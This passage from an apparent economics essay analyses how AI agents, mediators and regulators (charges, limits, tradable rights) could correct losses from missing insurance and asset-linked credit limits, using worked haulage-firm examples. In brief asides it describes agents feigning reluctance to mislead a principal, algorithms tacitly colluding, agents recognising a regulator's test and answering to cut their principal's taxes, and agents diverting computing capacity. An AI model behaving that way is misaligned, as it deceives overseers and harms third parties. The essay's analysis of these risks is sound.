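The growers never borrow, so this experiment would test only the effects of missing insurance. To test the other channel, an experimenter could give agents trucks, tie their credit to the truck price and put them through a slump. The planner would limit borrowing before the slump and provide no extra credit once it began. The experimenter would have to count gains and losses to the investors who buy the trucks as well as to the firms that sell them, and let the winners compensate the losers in the good year.

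## Whether the principals or their agents could correct the loss themselves

If a coordinated change would make every principal better off, the principals have a reason to arrange it without waiting for a government. AI agents may be better than people at making such arrangements. The missing insurance is the obvious place to start, because in Lee and Zeckhauser's example of the wheat and bean growers, full insurance was worth about ten times as much as a joint planting plan.

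### Cheaper contracts

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, makes the best case for new insurance markets. It argues that the main economic promise of AI agents is to cut transaction costs, which include the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. Agents could do this work very cheaply, so trades and market designs that worked only in theory might become practical.

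Some markets are missing because of such costs. In the model of *Endogenously Incomplete Markets*, financial firms choose which contracts to offer, and markets stay incomplete because each contract has a fixed cost and a further cost that grows with trading. Suppose a contract that pays when freight rates fall would cost 400,000 a year to run, and each of the 400 haulage firms would gain 800 a year from it before fees. The fee would have to be 1,000 per firm, which is more than each would gain, so nobody offers the contract. If AI agents cut the running cost to 100,000, the fee falls to 250 and each firm gains 550 a year after paying it. Cheap computing is a precedent. Magill and Quinzii, in *Incomplete Markets*, credit it with the rapid spread of complex financial contracts in the thirty years before they wrote.

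Hidden information is harder to overcome. Faster haggling does not help an insurer that cannot tell a careful haulage firm from a careless one. The insurer could offer a menu of policies that leads firms to sort themselves. For example, if the cheapest policy covers only part of a loss, only careful firms will want it. According to *Perfected Markets*, suitably priced menus can achieve the best outcome possible given what insurers cannot see, but they are vulnerable to new insurers that enter in search of profit. A rival can design a policy that attracts only the careful firms and leave the original insurer with the rest. Agents that compare every policy on the market within seconds would make this poaching easier.

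The other lasting obstacle is that people may break their promises. AI agents can monitor a contract cheaply, and Shahidi and colleagues count enforcement among the costs that will fall. But a firm with no cash in a slump cannot pay what it owes, however closely an agent monitors it. Cheaper contracts also don't address credit limits that depend on the price of trucks.

A few markets may be missing only because buyers expect sellers to default. Magill and Quinzii describe a model by Dubey, Geanakoplos and Shubik in which the buyers of a contract receive the average of what all its sellers deliver. If nobody trades the contract, buyers never see evidence against their belief. They therefore stay away, and the low price keeps honest sellers away too. The three economists rule out this outcome by assuming an outsider, such as a government, that trades a little of every contract and always pays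 in full. A few rich principals could perhaps have their agents make these trades.

### When one more market makes things worse

AI agents would probably open some of the missing markets and leave others closed. Opening a new market can leave everybody worse off. *On the Optimality of Equilibrium when the Market Structure is Incomplete* (Hart, 1975) gives an example in which adding one financial contract has this effect, though economists had assumed that any additional market would help. A simplified version of Newbery and Stiglitz's case of trade without insurance, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen.

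Two islands each have equal numbers of farmers and townspeople. A farm planted with grain yields 9 tonnes in a good year and 1 tonne in a bad year, while turnips always yield 5 tonnes. Good and bad years are equally likely, and when one island has a good year for grain, the other has a bad one. Each townsperson spends 100 on grain and 100 on turnips, whatever they cost.

Without trade between the islands, farmers plant half their land with grain. A typical farmer sells 4.5 tonnes at 22 in a good year and half a tonne at 200 in a bad year, so grain earns her 100 either way. Her turnips bring her total earnings to 200 every year.

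Now AI agents make it cheap to buy from the other island. No townsperson's agent will pay 200 for grain that costs 22 on the other island, so the two prices become equal. The islands' combined harvest is the same every year, so the price is too. A farmer's income from grain now depends on her own harvest and is 180 in a good year and 20 in a bad one. To avoid this risk, farmers cut grain to 24% of their land, which leaves townspeople with too little grain and too many turnips.

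| | Farmer's income (good year, bad year) | Sure income a farmer would like equally well | Land in grain | Townsperson's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 200, 200 | 200 | 50% | 2.24 |
| Trade | 280, 120 | 156 | 24% | 2.14 |
| Trade and insurance | 200, 200 | 200 | 50% | 2.50 |

The farmers here have a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 3, and a townsperson's welfare is the average of √(grain × turnips). Trade alone hurts both groups, even though every agent that bought from the cheaper island served its principal well. If farmers on the two islands could also insure one another, trade would help the townspeople and leave the farmers' income as steady as before.

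The example depends on farmers who strongly dislike risk. If they were less risk-averse, the townspeople would gain from trade. But the danger is more general. Magill and Quinzii explain that when there are few kinds of people and many missing markets, a new contract can help everyone, harm everyone, or help some and harm others, depending on what it pays in each state. People benefit from a new way to move money between states, but the resulting price changes can outweigh that benefit.

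Someone therefore has to choose the right contract to add. An exchange that earns its income from commissions would pick the one people trade most. Magill and Quinzii say this goes in the right direction but misses the best choice when some people dislike risk more than others.

### Bargaining among everyone affected

The principals could negotiate a joint plan instead of waiting for a new market. According to the Coase theorem, people affected by an externality will reach an efficient agreement if their rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. AI agents seem to make such an agreement more feasible because they can negotiate day and night at almost no cost.

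Suppose, as in the earlier example of credit tied to truck prices, that each haulage firm gains 60 if every firm enters a slump owing 1,000 less, and that borrowing less costs each firm 20 in lost business. All 400 firms would come out 40 ahead if they all cut back. But one firm's cut raises the truck price so little that each firm, including the one that made the cut, gains only 0.15. A firm that keeps borrowing while the other 399 cut back gains 59.85. Every agent can therefore work out that its own firm should keep borrowing and let the others sign an agreement to cut back.

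The firms could agree that the deal takes effect only if all 400 sign. A firm then gains nothing by staying out, but any firm can veto a total gain of 16,000, and the last to sign can demand a large part of it. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal often does better with a negotiator who is less desperate to agree, and that a principal can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a person's. They warn of a race to the bottom that could destroy the gains from bargaining. If all 400 firms used stubborn agents, they might never reach a deal.

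Unlike human negotiators, AI agents may be able to read each other's code. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by Tennenholtz showing that two programs can cooperate, even if they play only once, in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other. For example, each program can cooperate only if the other's code contains the same rule. The haulage firms could similarly give their agents a rule to cut borrowing only if all 400 agents have that rule.

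Such a rule would enforce the deal without a court, provided that no owner could later change the code or borrow by another route. But it would not make the firms install it. A rule that requires all 400 firms to take part fails if one refuses, while allowing ten refusals gives firms a reason to be among the ten.

Private information causes a separate problem. Suppose borrowing less costs 20 for each of 300 firms and 100 for each of the other 100, which are growing fast. A joint cut is still worth 8,000 in total, but the growing firms need 40 each in compensation. Outsiders cannot see which firms are growing, so a faithful agent will claim that its firm is one of them. If all 400 firms claim the 40, the claims total 16,000 and no firm is left to pay them.

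A fee would work better than compensation. If any firm could pay 30 to avoid the cut, only the growing firms would pay, because the others lose only 20 by borrowing less. If 300 firms cut and shared the fees, they would each end up 35 ahead, and the growing firms would each end up 15 ahead. But every firm would have to either cut or pay, and private negotiators cannot compel a firm that would rather do neither. Exchanges could meet the same need by running a market in tradable rights, and *A Market Based Solution for Fire Sales and Other Pecuniary Externalities* looks for a broadly similar remedy.

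Software can sometimes learn what payment the other side needs. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, studies a principal that pays an agent to choose actions that help the principal, as when an insurer offers a client discounts. The principal first tests which payments work, then uses them to guide the agent. Under Helou's assumptions, the average loss compared with the best joint outcome shrinks towards zero over time.

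But an agent that saw what was happening could act reluctant during the experiments to raise its price, and Helou cites other work on agents that mislead the principal in this way. This bargain also involves only two parties, whereas a haulage deal would need to cover several hundred firms, the investors who buy their trucks, and firms that do not exist yet but will later buy trucks second-hand.

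### Mediators

A third party might be able to correct the loss when the principals and their agents cannot. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) treats the choice of an AI agent as a game between the principals and proposes mediators that change the game's rules, payoffs or information. In its main example, two firms use agents to bargain over a contract. Each firm chooses between a strong, costly model and a cheap one. Firm 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the deal more efficient but shifts bargaining power to firm 2.

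| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use cheap models, and firm 2 uses the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both use strong models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both use cheap models without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Whatever the other firm does, each firm does best with the cheap model, and firm 2 does best with the tool. They end up in the first row, although both would prefer the second. If a mediator bans the tool, they move to the third row. Madmon and Tennenholtz call this an improvement because the total rises, but firm 2 loses 0.05. Firm 1 gains 0.72 and would have to pass more than 0.05 of that to firm 2 to make both better off.

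Mediators can also use payments, sometimes at no cost. In another example, two firms choose a format for their agents to communicate in. Both lose if the formats differ, but each prefers a different one. The mediator promises firm 1 a bonus if it uses its preferred format and firm 2 uses the other. Firm 1 is then certain to use its preferred format, so firm 2 does best to use it too, and the mediator never has to pay.

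The haulage firms could use a deposit in much the same way. A firm that breaks the agreement while the others keep it gains 19.85, so a deposit of 20 would deter it, and no firm would lose its deposit. It would again be difficult to get every firm to join. A platform that all the firms need for their loans could require the deposit, but if it earns a commission on lending, it has no obvious reason to reduce borrowing.

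Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest two gentler methods, which suit other problems better. A mediator can recommend an action to each party, but this works only if each party does best by following the recommendation when the others do. It might stop a bank run, but not the haulage firms' borrowing. A mediator can also choose what information to release, which helps if principals choose badly because they know too little, but does not prevent the losses from missing insurance.

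Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation may stifle innovation or hurt people outside the game, and that in open-source or decentralised systems often nobody has the power to impose it. They suggest requiring that no party lose and including affected outsiders in the model. A mediator that followed this advice in the truck market would need to know much of what the haulage firms keep from one another.

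### One provider for many principals

A provider whose agents act for hundreds of firms is large enough to move prices, so it might take into account the effects that each firm ignores. Pinter examines this in his model of agents that divert computing capacity from useful work. He divides the firms into equal groups and gives each group one AI controller, which values its clients' income and its agents' test scores.

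A controller notices two things that a single agent would ignore. Useful work raises demand for labour and therefore the wages its clients pay, which is a reason to divert more. Diversion makes a common loss more likely, which is a reason to divert less. The controller multiplies the ordinary return on useful work by

1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)e·a/γ,

where α is the controller's share of all firms, ℓ and γ measure how strongly output responds to labour and to useful AI work, a is the capacity in useful use, and e is the percentage fall in the income firms expect to keep when one more unit goes to diversion. The second term is the wage effect and the third is the risk effect.

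Pinter concludes that common control can raise or lower diversion, because its wage effect raises diversion and its risk effect lowers it. Both effects grow in proportion to α, so the number of controllers determines the size of the change but not its direction. With the central estimates that Pinter collected from language models, the wage effect is at least four times the risk effect, according to a new calculation from his formula. Common control would then increase diversion, and the increase would grow as fewer controllers served more firms. A much greater risk of a common loss would reverse the result.

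A provider that was faithful to its clients and served all 400 haulage firms would weigh the full gain of 60 against the cost of 20 and have every firm borrow 1,000 less. If it served only 100 firms, it would count a gain of 15 per client and choose a smaller cut in borrowing. The other 300 firms would benefit without bearing the cost, which gives clients a reason to leave the provider.

A greater danger is that such a provider would also notice freight rates. Suppose each firm carries 100 loads at 500 each, and the provider has all the firms buy fewer trucks until rates rise by 1%. If the number of loads hardly changes, each firm takes in about 500 more, far more than the 40 it gains from the lower debt. The firms' customers pay for this, as the sellers did under the toll on crowded trades. A plan to borrow less and a plan to fix prices could look much the same from outside, because in both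 cases competing firms cut back together on a shared provider's advice.

Agents may also end up colluding without a shared provider. In one study of financial trading that Hadfield and Koh review, algorithms stopped making aggressive trades after losing money on them through bad luck, and eventually all of them traded cautiously, as if they had agreed to.

A provider that also served the shippers and truck buyers would have less reason to fix prices, because one client's gain would be another's loss. It would then see roughly what the planner in the theory sees. But it would advise both sides of every deal, and neither side could be sure of being served faithfully.

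### Agents with social goals

Developers could instead give each agent some concern for people other than its principal. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the agent would be socially as well as directly aligned. It would borrow a little less than its firm would like because it would also consider the benefit to other firms.

To do this well, the agent would have to know a great deal about other people. In a slump, it would need to know how much more the firms value money than the truck buyers do, how many trucks the average firm sells, and how much the price responds. If the firms are actually buying trucks, an agent that borrows less out of concern for them harms them. Korinek and Balwit warn that using a bad measure of social welfare does harm even with the best intentions.

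A provider or public body could estimate the effect on behalf of all agents and publish one figure, such as 4% on debt due in a slump, for socially minded agents to treat as a cost. But whoever published the figure would still need to know facts such as how badly each firm needs cash, and other research is training agents to guard facts like these. *Loyal Agents* (2026) treats loyalty as control over information and trains agents to protect a principal's strategic interests while sharing what a task requires.

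Customers are also likely to pay for loyalty. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to want agents that are "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful". *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests whether 13 leading models stay loyal to the person they represent when someone else pushes back. Its remedies reduce harmful leaks but also make the models refuse more legitimate requests, so loyalty is still imperfect, though developers are working on it. Korinek and Balwit expect that social alignment "may be an afterthought" for an AI system's creator.

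How much an agent's social goals cost its principal depends on how strong they are. Suppose a haulage firm's cost of borrowing less rises with the square of the cut, so that a cut of 1,000 costs 20 and a cut of 500 costs 5. Everyone still gains 60 for each 1,000 that all the firms cut. An agent that gives other firms' gains a tenth of the weight it gives its own firm's would then make the cut in the first row.

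| Weight on other firms' gains | Cut in debt | Cost to the agent's own firm | Net gain per firm if all agents do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 0.45 | 8.55 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 11.25 | 33.75 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 45.00 | 45.00 |

A firm that switched to a fully loyal agent while the others kept theirs would save almost all of the cost in the third column. If agents cared about all firms equally, switching would be worth about 45, and firms would probably leave. If agents gave other firms a weight of only a tenth, switching would be worth less than half a unit, which a firm might never notice, and the firms would still obtain almost a fifth of the largest possible gain. Weak social goals are therefore much easier to sustain than strong ones.

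Principals may also willingly accept some cost. Korinek and Balwit point out that most people are not purely selfish, and that employees, customers and shareholders put pressure on companies that behave badly. They favour imposing some social norms directly on AI systems, partly because an algorithm's decisions can be easier to check than those of many employees, such as loan officers.

They would limit such norms to choices on which society broadly agrees, and price effects meet this condition only in part. Keeping credit available may cost others less than the firms gain, but when the firms gain by selling trucks at a higher price, the buyers pay for it. An agent that decides on its own to borrow less imposes that loss on the buyers without asking them, and it cannot compensate them.

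## Which public interventions could help

A government can make every haulage firm take part and can pay those who would otherwise lose. The firms and their agents cannot do either themselves. The government still needs to know what is causing the loss, because a remedy for one cause may be useless or harmful for another.

| Cause of the loss | Possible instrument | What the regulator must know |
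|---|---|---|
| Credit limits that depend on asset prices | A charge on debt due in a slump, or a limit on debt | How lenders set limits, how far prices respond, and what extra credit is worth to firms |
| No insurance against a public event, such as a fall in freight rates | A public contract that pays when the event happens | The odds of the event |
| No insurance, and no way to supply it | A charge or subsidy on borrowing, or tradable rights | For a charge, who buys and sells in each state and who needs money most. For rights, what each trader owns and will want to trade |
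| Hidden quality or hidden effort | A tax or subsidy on related goods | How the tax changes average quality or care |

### Setting one charge

In the earlier example of firms that borrow against their trucks, each unit of debt that every firm avoided brought a gain of 0.06. Faithful agents ignore this gain because it goes to other firms. Under Dávila and Korinek's scheme, the government would charge 6% on debt due in a slump and return the revenue to firms in equal payments, regardless of how much each firm borrows.

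Suppose again that cutting its debt by 1,000 costs a firm 20 in lost business, and that this cost rises with the square of the cut. With the charge in place, each agent cuts debt until the next unit would cost its firm 0.06, which happens at a cut of 1,500. Agents that cared equally about all the firms would also cut 1,500, but these agents still serve only their own principals. A firm that then owes 8,500 pays 510 in charges and receives 510 back. It loses 45 in business and gains 90 from easier credit. If it returned to its old level of debt, it would recover the 45 but pay another 90 in charges.

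The regulator can look for the right rate by raising the charge in steps. The distortion grows with the rate, as it does with the subsidy for better brakes, so Greenwald and Stiglitz would stop when the next increase would cost as much as it gains. For the haulage firms, raising the charge from 3% to 4% cuts debt by another 250 per firm, which is worth 15 and costs 8.75. Raising it from 6% to 7% is also worth 15 but costs 16.25.

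The government can estimate the cost from its own revenue. At a rate of 3%, if debt falls by 250, revenue falls by 7.5, which is close to the 8.75 that firms lose. The benefit is harder to measure, and it shrinks as credit gets easier, because an extra unit of credit is then worth less to firms. The correct charge depends on conditions after the firms have adjusted, so a rate calculated from the unregulated market will usually be somewhat too high.

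Dávila and Korinek also show how to set the charge for any kind of loan. The regulator multiplies the repayment due in each state by the charge for that state, then adds up the results. The slump charge of 0.06 is in today's money, so it already allows for the chance that no slump occurs. If debt due in a boom does no harm, a loan that requires a repayment of 1,000 in either state bears a charge of 60. A loan that requires only 500 in a slump bears a charge of 30, however much it requires in a boom. Firms then have a reason to ask for loans that fall due mainly in good times. A flat charge on all borrowing doesn't encourage this, which is why it achieved almost nothing in Bocola and Lorenzoni's model.

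A similar calculation applies to trucks, if the number of trucks does not affect their price. A truck that earns 50 in a slump helps its owner's finances as much as 50 in savings, so it should receive a subsidy of 3. A truck that costs 40 to keep on the road in a slump should carry a charge of 2.4.

### One rate or many

The correct charge generally differs between types of trader as well as between states. Suppose half the firms are long-distance hauliers, which put any spare cash into trucks, and the other half are couriers, which mostly spend it on other things. A reduction in a haulier's debt then supports truck prices more than an equal reduction in a courier's, so the correct charges might be 9% for hauliers and 3% for couriers.

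The law may require one rate for everybody. Dávila and Korinek note that the best single rate is a weighted average of the individual ones. Here that would be 6% if both types count equally. Hauliers then cut their debt too little and couriers too much. With the same costs as before, the average gain is 45 per firm, compared with 56.25 under separate rates. A schedule that applies to everyone but sets different rates for borrowing and lending can sometimes do as well as separate rates, because different types of trader then face different rates.

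The regulator can tax either borrowers or lenders, because both care only about what they pay or receive after tax. Suppose investors buy trucks with some of the money firms repay, which also supports the price a little. A full scheme might then charge firms 6% on their debt and pay investors a subsidy of 1.5% on their lending. The regulator can get the same result by charging firms 4.5% and paying investors no subsidy, if it adjusts its lump-sum payments so that neither side becomes richer.

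Dávila and Korinek count up to three such degrees of freedom, but the other two exist only in special cases. If a firm has already put all its money into trucks, or has borrowed up to a fixed limit, borrowing and buying trucks are in effect one decision, so one tax can replace two.

The formula does not determine how to share the gains. When a market is inefficient, many outcomes would make everyone better off, and each requires its own tax rates and payments. The government's choice of outcome can even determine whether it needs a tax or a subsidy.

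### Limits on borrowing and on positions

Instead of charging for debt, a regulator can limit it, but a limit wastes more if firms differ in ways the regulator cannot see. Suppose again that cutting debt by 1,000 costs 20 each for 300 of the haulage firms and 100 each for the 100 growing firms, and that these costs rise with the square of the cut. A charge of 6% leads the first group to cut 1,500 each and the growing firms to cut 300 each, an average of 1,200. Requiring every firm to cut 1,200 reduces total debt by the same amount, but the net gain per firm falls from 36 to 14.4 because the growing firms have to give up their most profitable business.

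*A Pigovian Approach to Liquidity Regulation* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion about banks that fund their lending with short-term borrowing, which can become unavailable to all of them at once. If banks differ in the quality of their lending opportunities, a tax on short-term funding contains the risk and preserves the quality of credit, while fixed funding ratios distort lending. Requirements to hold a buffer of liquid assets either fail completely or work like a tax with extra waste. They may also restrain banks least when the temptation to lend too much is strongest.

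Limits have advantages in other cases. Perotti and Suarez, in *Systemic risk regulation: Pigouvian taxes or quantity regulation*, connect the choice to Martin Weitzman's 1974 comparison of charges and limits. The better tool depends on how strongly banks respond, and regulators know too little about individual banks to tailor rules to each one. A charge will hardly deter a bank that gambles because others would bear its losses, but a limit will stop it. A limit is also attractive if the danger begins suddenly. In Uribe and Schmitt-Grohé's model, falling prices and shrinking credit do serious damage only once people reach their borrowing limits. A regulator who knows roughly where that point lies may care more about keeping total debt below it than about limiting firms' costs.

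*The real effects of borrower-based macroprudential policy* uses tax and housing records to study how households responded to a Dutch rule that capped mortgages relative to the value of the home. Households borrowed much less, and many borrowed exactly the maximum. Although they ran down their cash to meet the limit, they had less financial distress afterwards and kept their spending steadier when they lost income. These results cover only the borrowers, so they do not show whether the rule also helped other people by steadying house prices.

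Borrowers may also turn to lenders that the rules don't cover. Dávila and Walther (2024), in *Corrective Regulation with Imperfect Instruments*, study how to regulate when some decisions, such as these loans, escape regulation. The best policy depends on how much activity moves to unregulated lenders and how much harm it does there. Suppose a tighter limit cuts each haulage firm's bank debt by 1,000, which would bring a benefit of 60 if the firm borrowed nothing elsewhere, but it borrows 400 from other lenders. If both kinds of debt do equal harm, the benefit falls to 36. If the other lenders demand repayment sooner in a slump, so that their loans do three times as much harm, the benefit becomes a loss of 12.

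A position limit, which caps how much of an asset one trader may hold, mainly addresses market power. Four hundred firms could each stay far below the cap and still together own enough trucks to depress the price in a slump. To reduce that risk, the regulator would have to know the firms' combined holdings and tighten the cap as those holdings grew.

### Rights to trade at a chosen price

Charges and limits both require the regulator to decide how much borrowing or saving is right. Kilenthong and Townsend (2014), in *A Market Based Solution to Price Externalities*, propose leaving that decision to a market. They base their proposal on markets in pollution permits, where a factory must buy the right to emit smoke. In their setting, the harm comes from a future price, so people buy and sell rights to trade at a particular future price.

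Their later paper, *A Market Based Solution for Fire Sales and Other Pecuniary Externalities*, gives a small example with two goods, a storable one, called grain here, and a perishable one, called milk. Half of the people have 3 units of each good now and will have 1 unit of each later. The other half have 1 unit of each now and will have 3 later. With loans, everyone would consume 2 units of each good in both periods, and nobody would store anything.

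Without loans, each person who is rich now stores 1.36 units of grain, partly to sell it later. That much storage raises the price of grain to 2.29 units of milk now and lowers it to 0.557 later. Rights to trade change this in four steps.

1. Today, organisers open many exchanges, each labelled with a different future price of grain.
2. Each person chooses one exchange and decides how much grain to store.
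3. Anyone who will later want to buy milk there must buy one right per unit today. Anyone who will want to sell milk receives the same price per unit. The price of rights adjusts until the two sides match in every exchange.
4. Later, people trade only within their own exchange, at the price on its label. Supply equals demand at that price because the rights already balance.

In the example, everybody chooses the exchange labelled 0.597. Each person who is rich now buys 0.297 rights at 1.21 each, and so pays 0.36 units of milk to someone who is poor now. Storing grain also becomes more expensive, because a person who stores one more unit will want to buy about 0.34 more milk later and needs that many more rights. By a new calculation from the paper's formulas, this adds about 0.41 to a grain price of 2.01, much like a 20% tax on storage. The scheme therefore reduces storage from 1.36 to 1.18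 without requiring anyone to consider other people's welfare.

The arrangement partly replaces the missing loan. People who are poor now receive milk today, when they need it most, and in return pay more for grain later. Their utility rises from −2.572 to −2.390, but the utility of people who are rich now falls slightly, from −2.253 to −2.293. For everybody to gain, the government would have to compensate those who are rich now.

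Kilenthong and Townsend stress that no regulator has to calculate the size of an intervention. The organisers must still register traders and prevent them from dealing outside their own exchange. They must also know how much each person will want to trade later, given what she owns and stores, because this determines how many rights she needs. A person who could hide some of her grain would pay too little. The later paper notes that electronic registers of securities already exist and that some markets restrict who may trade.

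Uncertainty makes the number of exchanges a problem, because each exchange's label has to give a price for every state. Ten states with five possible prices each would require almost ten million exchanges. Nearly all would be empty, but organisers could not close them early because nobody knows in advance which ones traders will want. AI agents could easily search a list that long, but preventing side deals might be harder among them than among people.

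### Supplying the missing trade

Charges and tradable rights do not create the missing insurance. In the wheat and bean example, that insurance was worth far more than coordination, so a sensible first question is whether a government could supply it.

A government could cover some risks itself. For example, it could sell haulage firms the contract on published freight rates described earlier. Hidden information does not prevent this kind of contract. Because it can raise taxes, a government is more likely than a private seller to pay in a severe slump. The main difficulty would be setting the price. If the government underestimated the risk of a slump, it would charge too little, and firms would buy too many trucks at the taxpayer's expense.

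When hidden information has destroyed an insurance market, a government can make insurance compulsory. In the earlier example of breakdown insurance, only the riskiest of five equal groups of firms stayed insured. If every firm must buy insurance at the average cost of 300, safe firms cannot leave, and the insurance is worth on average 30 more per firm than it costs. But firms in the two safest groups lose, because they pay 300 for insurance worth only 110 and 220 to them respectively, and the government cannot tell which firms to compensate. All the firms might have agreed to the scheme before they knew their own risk.

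A central bank could also sell access to credit in advance. *A Market Based Solution for Fire Sales and Other Pecuniary Externalities* mentions a 2013 proposal by Jeremy Stein, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, to let banks pay a fee for the right to borrow from the central bank when money is scarce. This would directly ease borrowing limits, because the credit would remain available when collateral prices fell. However, *Overborrowing Underborrowing and Macroprudential Policy* finds that taxes on borrowing before a crisis should be larger when the government can also step in after one has begun.

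Hart's warning that a new market can leave everyone worse off also applies to public contracts. Before launching one, a government should estimate how it would change prices as well as how many people would buy it.

### Regulating under the wrong lending rule

A regulator who misunderstands how lenders set credit limits can do more harm than good. In the haulage example, lenders base those limits on the price of trucks. *Macroprudential Policy with Earnings-Based Borrowing Constraints* (Drechsel and Kim, 2022) cites evidence that only about 20% of credit to US firms depends mainly on the value of assets, while 80% depends on the borrower's earnings.

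Limits based on earnings reverse the usual argument for less borrowing. When firms borrow more today, they have less money next year. In Drechsel and Kim's model, people with less money are willing to work more, so wages fall. Lower wages raise firms' earnings, so lenders allow them more credit. Each firm ignores this benefit to other firms, so on this account firms borrow too little. A third kind of limit, which compares earnings with interest payments, can lead firms to borrow too much or too little.

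Drechsel and Kim calculated the best taxes for an economy where lenders look at assets, then imposed them on one where lenders look at earnings. They did this once with a fixed supply of labour and once with people choosing how much to work. The table shows the change in welfare compared with no policy, measured as a permanent percentage change in consumption.

| | Correct taxes | Taxes designed for asset-based lending | Difference, percentage points |
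|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labour supply | +0.60 | −1.95 | 2.55 |
| Variable labour supply | +0.60 | −0.52 | 1.12 |

These effects are large for this kind of research. Drechsel and Kim cite two earlier studies in which correcting borrowing was worth 0.135% and 0.3% of consumption.

But the reversed argument explains only part of the damage. Drechsel and Kim also isolated the part of each tax that corrects for credit limits. Applied alone, the mistaken version of this part lowers welfare by 0.47% with variable labour supply but by only 0.01% with fixed labour supply. Almost all of the largest loss therefore comes from distributive effects, which also depend on how lenders set limits. With fixed labour supply, the mistaken policy rightly taxes firms' borrowing, but at 21.1% instead of 8.2%. With variable labour supply, it taxes borrowing at 1.6% when a subsidy of 0.3% would be right.

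The losses give an idea of how sure a regulator should be about which lending rule applies. They are not forecasts, because the model has only three dates and no uncertainty, and Drechsel and Kim had to choose some of its numbers without data. If the correct taxes produce a gain of 0.60% under either lending rule and the mistaken ones produce a loss of 1.95%, a regulator would need to be more than 76% sure that lenders look at assets before imposing the taxes designed for that case.

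Ottonello, Perez and Varraso (2021), in *Are Collateral-Constraint Models Ready for Macroprudential Policy Design?*, find that the inefficiency arises when credit limits depend on the current price of collateral, but not when they depend only on its future price. They consider the second kind of model at least as plausible as the first, so they call for more evidence before regulators rely on either. In the haulage market, a regulator would have to find out whether lenders base credit limits on today's truck price or on the price they expect when the loan falls due. It might learn this from loan contracts, which would be easier to study than most of the other things it needs to know about.

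### When the traders are AI agents

None of these works on regulation considers AI agents, so any account of what agents would change is inference. The most useful change may be that regulators could learn more about how firms would behave. Sabarwal objected that a planner must know how people would respond to prices that have never occurred. A regulator cannot easily learn this from human managers, but it could give copies of firms' agents a range of hypothetical truck prices and record how much each would borrow, buy and sell. The results would help to estimate how far prices respond and who would be selling in a slump.

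A faithful agent that recognises such a test will give the regulator the answers that keep its principal's taxes low. Logs of real decisions are harder to fake, because a false entry would have to match a real trade, but they cover only prices that occurred. Regulators would probably need both tests and logs. They would also have to protect the logs, which, if leaked, would show a firm's rivals how it makes decisions.

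AI agents would also make complicated taxes easier to apply. A government could publish machine-readable charges for each type of borrower and each state of the economy, and an agent could calculate the charge on any loan before signing it. Firms could then easily handle separate rates for hauliers and couriers, or lower charges on loans whose terms ease in a slump. The regulator would still have to check each firm's type, because a haulier's agent would have an incentive to describe its firm as a courier.

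Faster reactions have drawbacks. If a government announces that a charge will rise next month, agents may borrow heavily within minutes. Agents will also look for every legal way around a rule, such as leasing trucks instead of borrowing to buy them, because their principals would want them to. The shift to unregulated lenders that Dávila and Walther study could then happen too quickly for regulators to respond.

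A public rule can also make agents act together, as the risk rules did in Kohli's simulation. A legal debt limit that tightened whenever truck prices fell would do the same kind of harm. Limits and charges should therefore restrain borrowing before a slump and not force sales during one. If agents are unfaithful, the right charge may also differ by industry, as it did in Pinter's model.

Governments could instead certify each agent as aligned before it may trade. This could help with agents that sell at a loss or divert computing capacity, but it would not help the haulage firms. An inspector would check whether each agent borrows the amount its firm would want at current prices, and all four hundred agents would pass. The loss comes from missing insurance and from credit tied to truck prices, which no inspection of a single agent can detect. A stricter certificate could require agents to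 borrow less than their firms want, but it would in effect be a borrowing limit, and the inspector would need the same figure of 0.06 that a tax authority needs.

### What governments know and want

Critics can fairly say that we learn little about real governments from a theorem about an ideal planner, because real governments may lack both the knowledge and the motive to do better than the market. Much of the evidence supports the concern about knowledge, since the correct policy can change direction depending on whether firms are buying or selling trucks and on how lenders set their limits.

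Caution protects a regulator against some of these errors. With the costs and benefits used earlier, a charge of 3%, half the correct rate, yields three-quarters of the possible gain. A charge of 12%, twice the correct rate, yields nothing, because firms lose as much business as they gain in credit. Getting the direction wrong is worse. In an earlier example, firms that bought trucks in a slump borrowed slightly too little, and each unit of debt they avoided did 0.02 of harm. A charge of 6% would cost each firm 75, while a charge of 1% would cost about 6. A regulator that is fairly confident of the direction but unsure of the size should therefore start with a low rate, and one that does not know the direction should not charge at all.

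Doing nothing is not neutral either, because many governments already encourage debt by letting firms deduct interest payments from taxable profit. If the evidence suggests that firms in some market borrow too much, a government could start by reducing that deduction, which takes less knowledge than designing a new tax with rates for each type and state.

The problem of motive is harder. A charge on debt does most good in a boom, when borrowers and lenders are making money and have most reason to oppose it. Interest groups can also use the theory to win favours. The proposed toll on crowded trades would have cost sellers more than it earned the ten allocators, yet its supporters could have presented it as a correction for an externality. Tradable rights would leave less to officials' discretion, but the savers in Kilenthong and Townsend's example would lose from the reform and might block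 it unless they were compensated.

A law could make such abuse harder by requiring the regulator to count gains and losses on both sides of every trade, publish the figures behind each rate, and let a charge lapse if later data do not support it. In the haulage market, those figures would include who sold trucks in the last slump, at what price, and how much credit the sellers lost as the price fell. Truck registers and loan contracts already contain much of this. But no record shows how much extra credit is worth to a firm, and firms that want a lower charge have reason to understate it.
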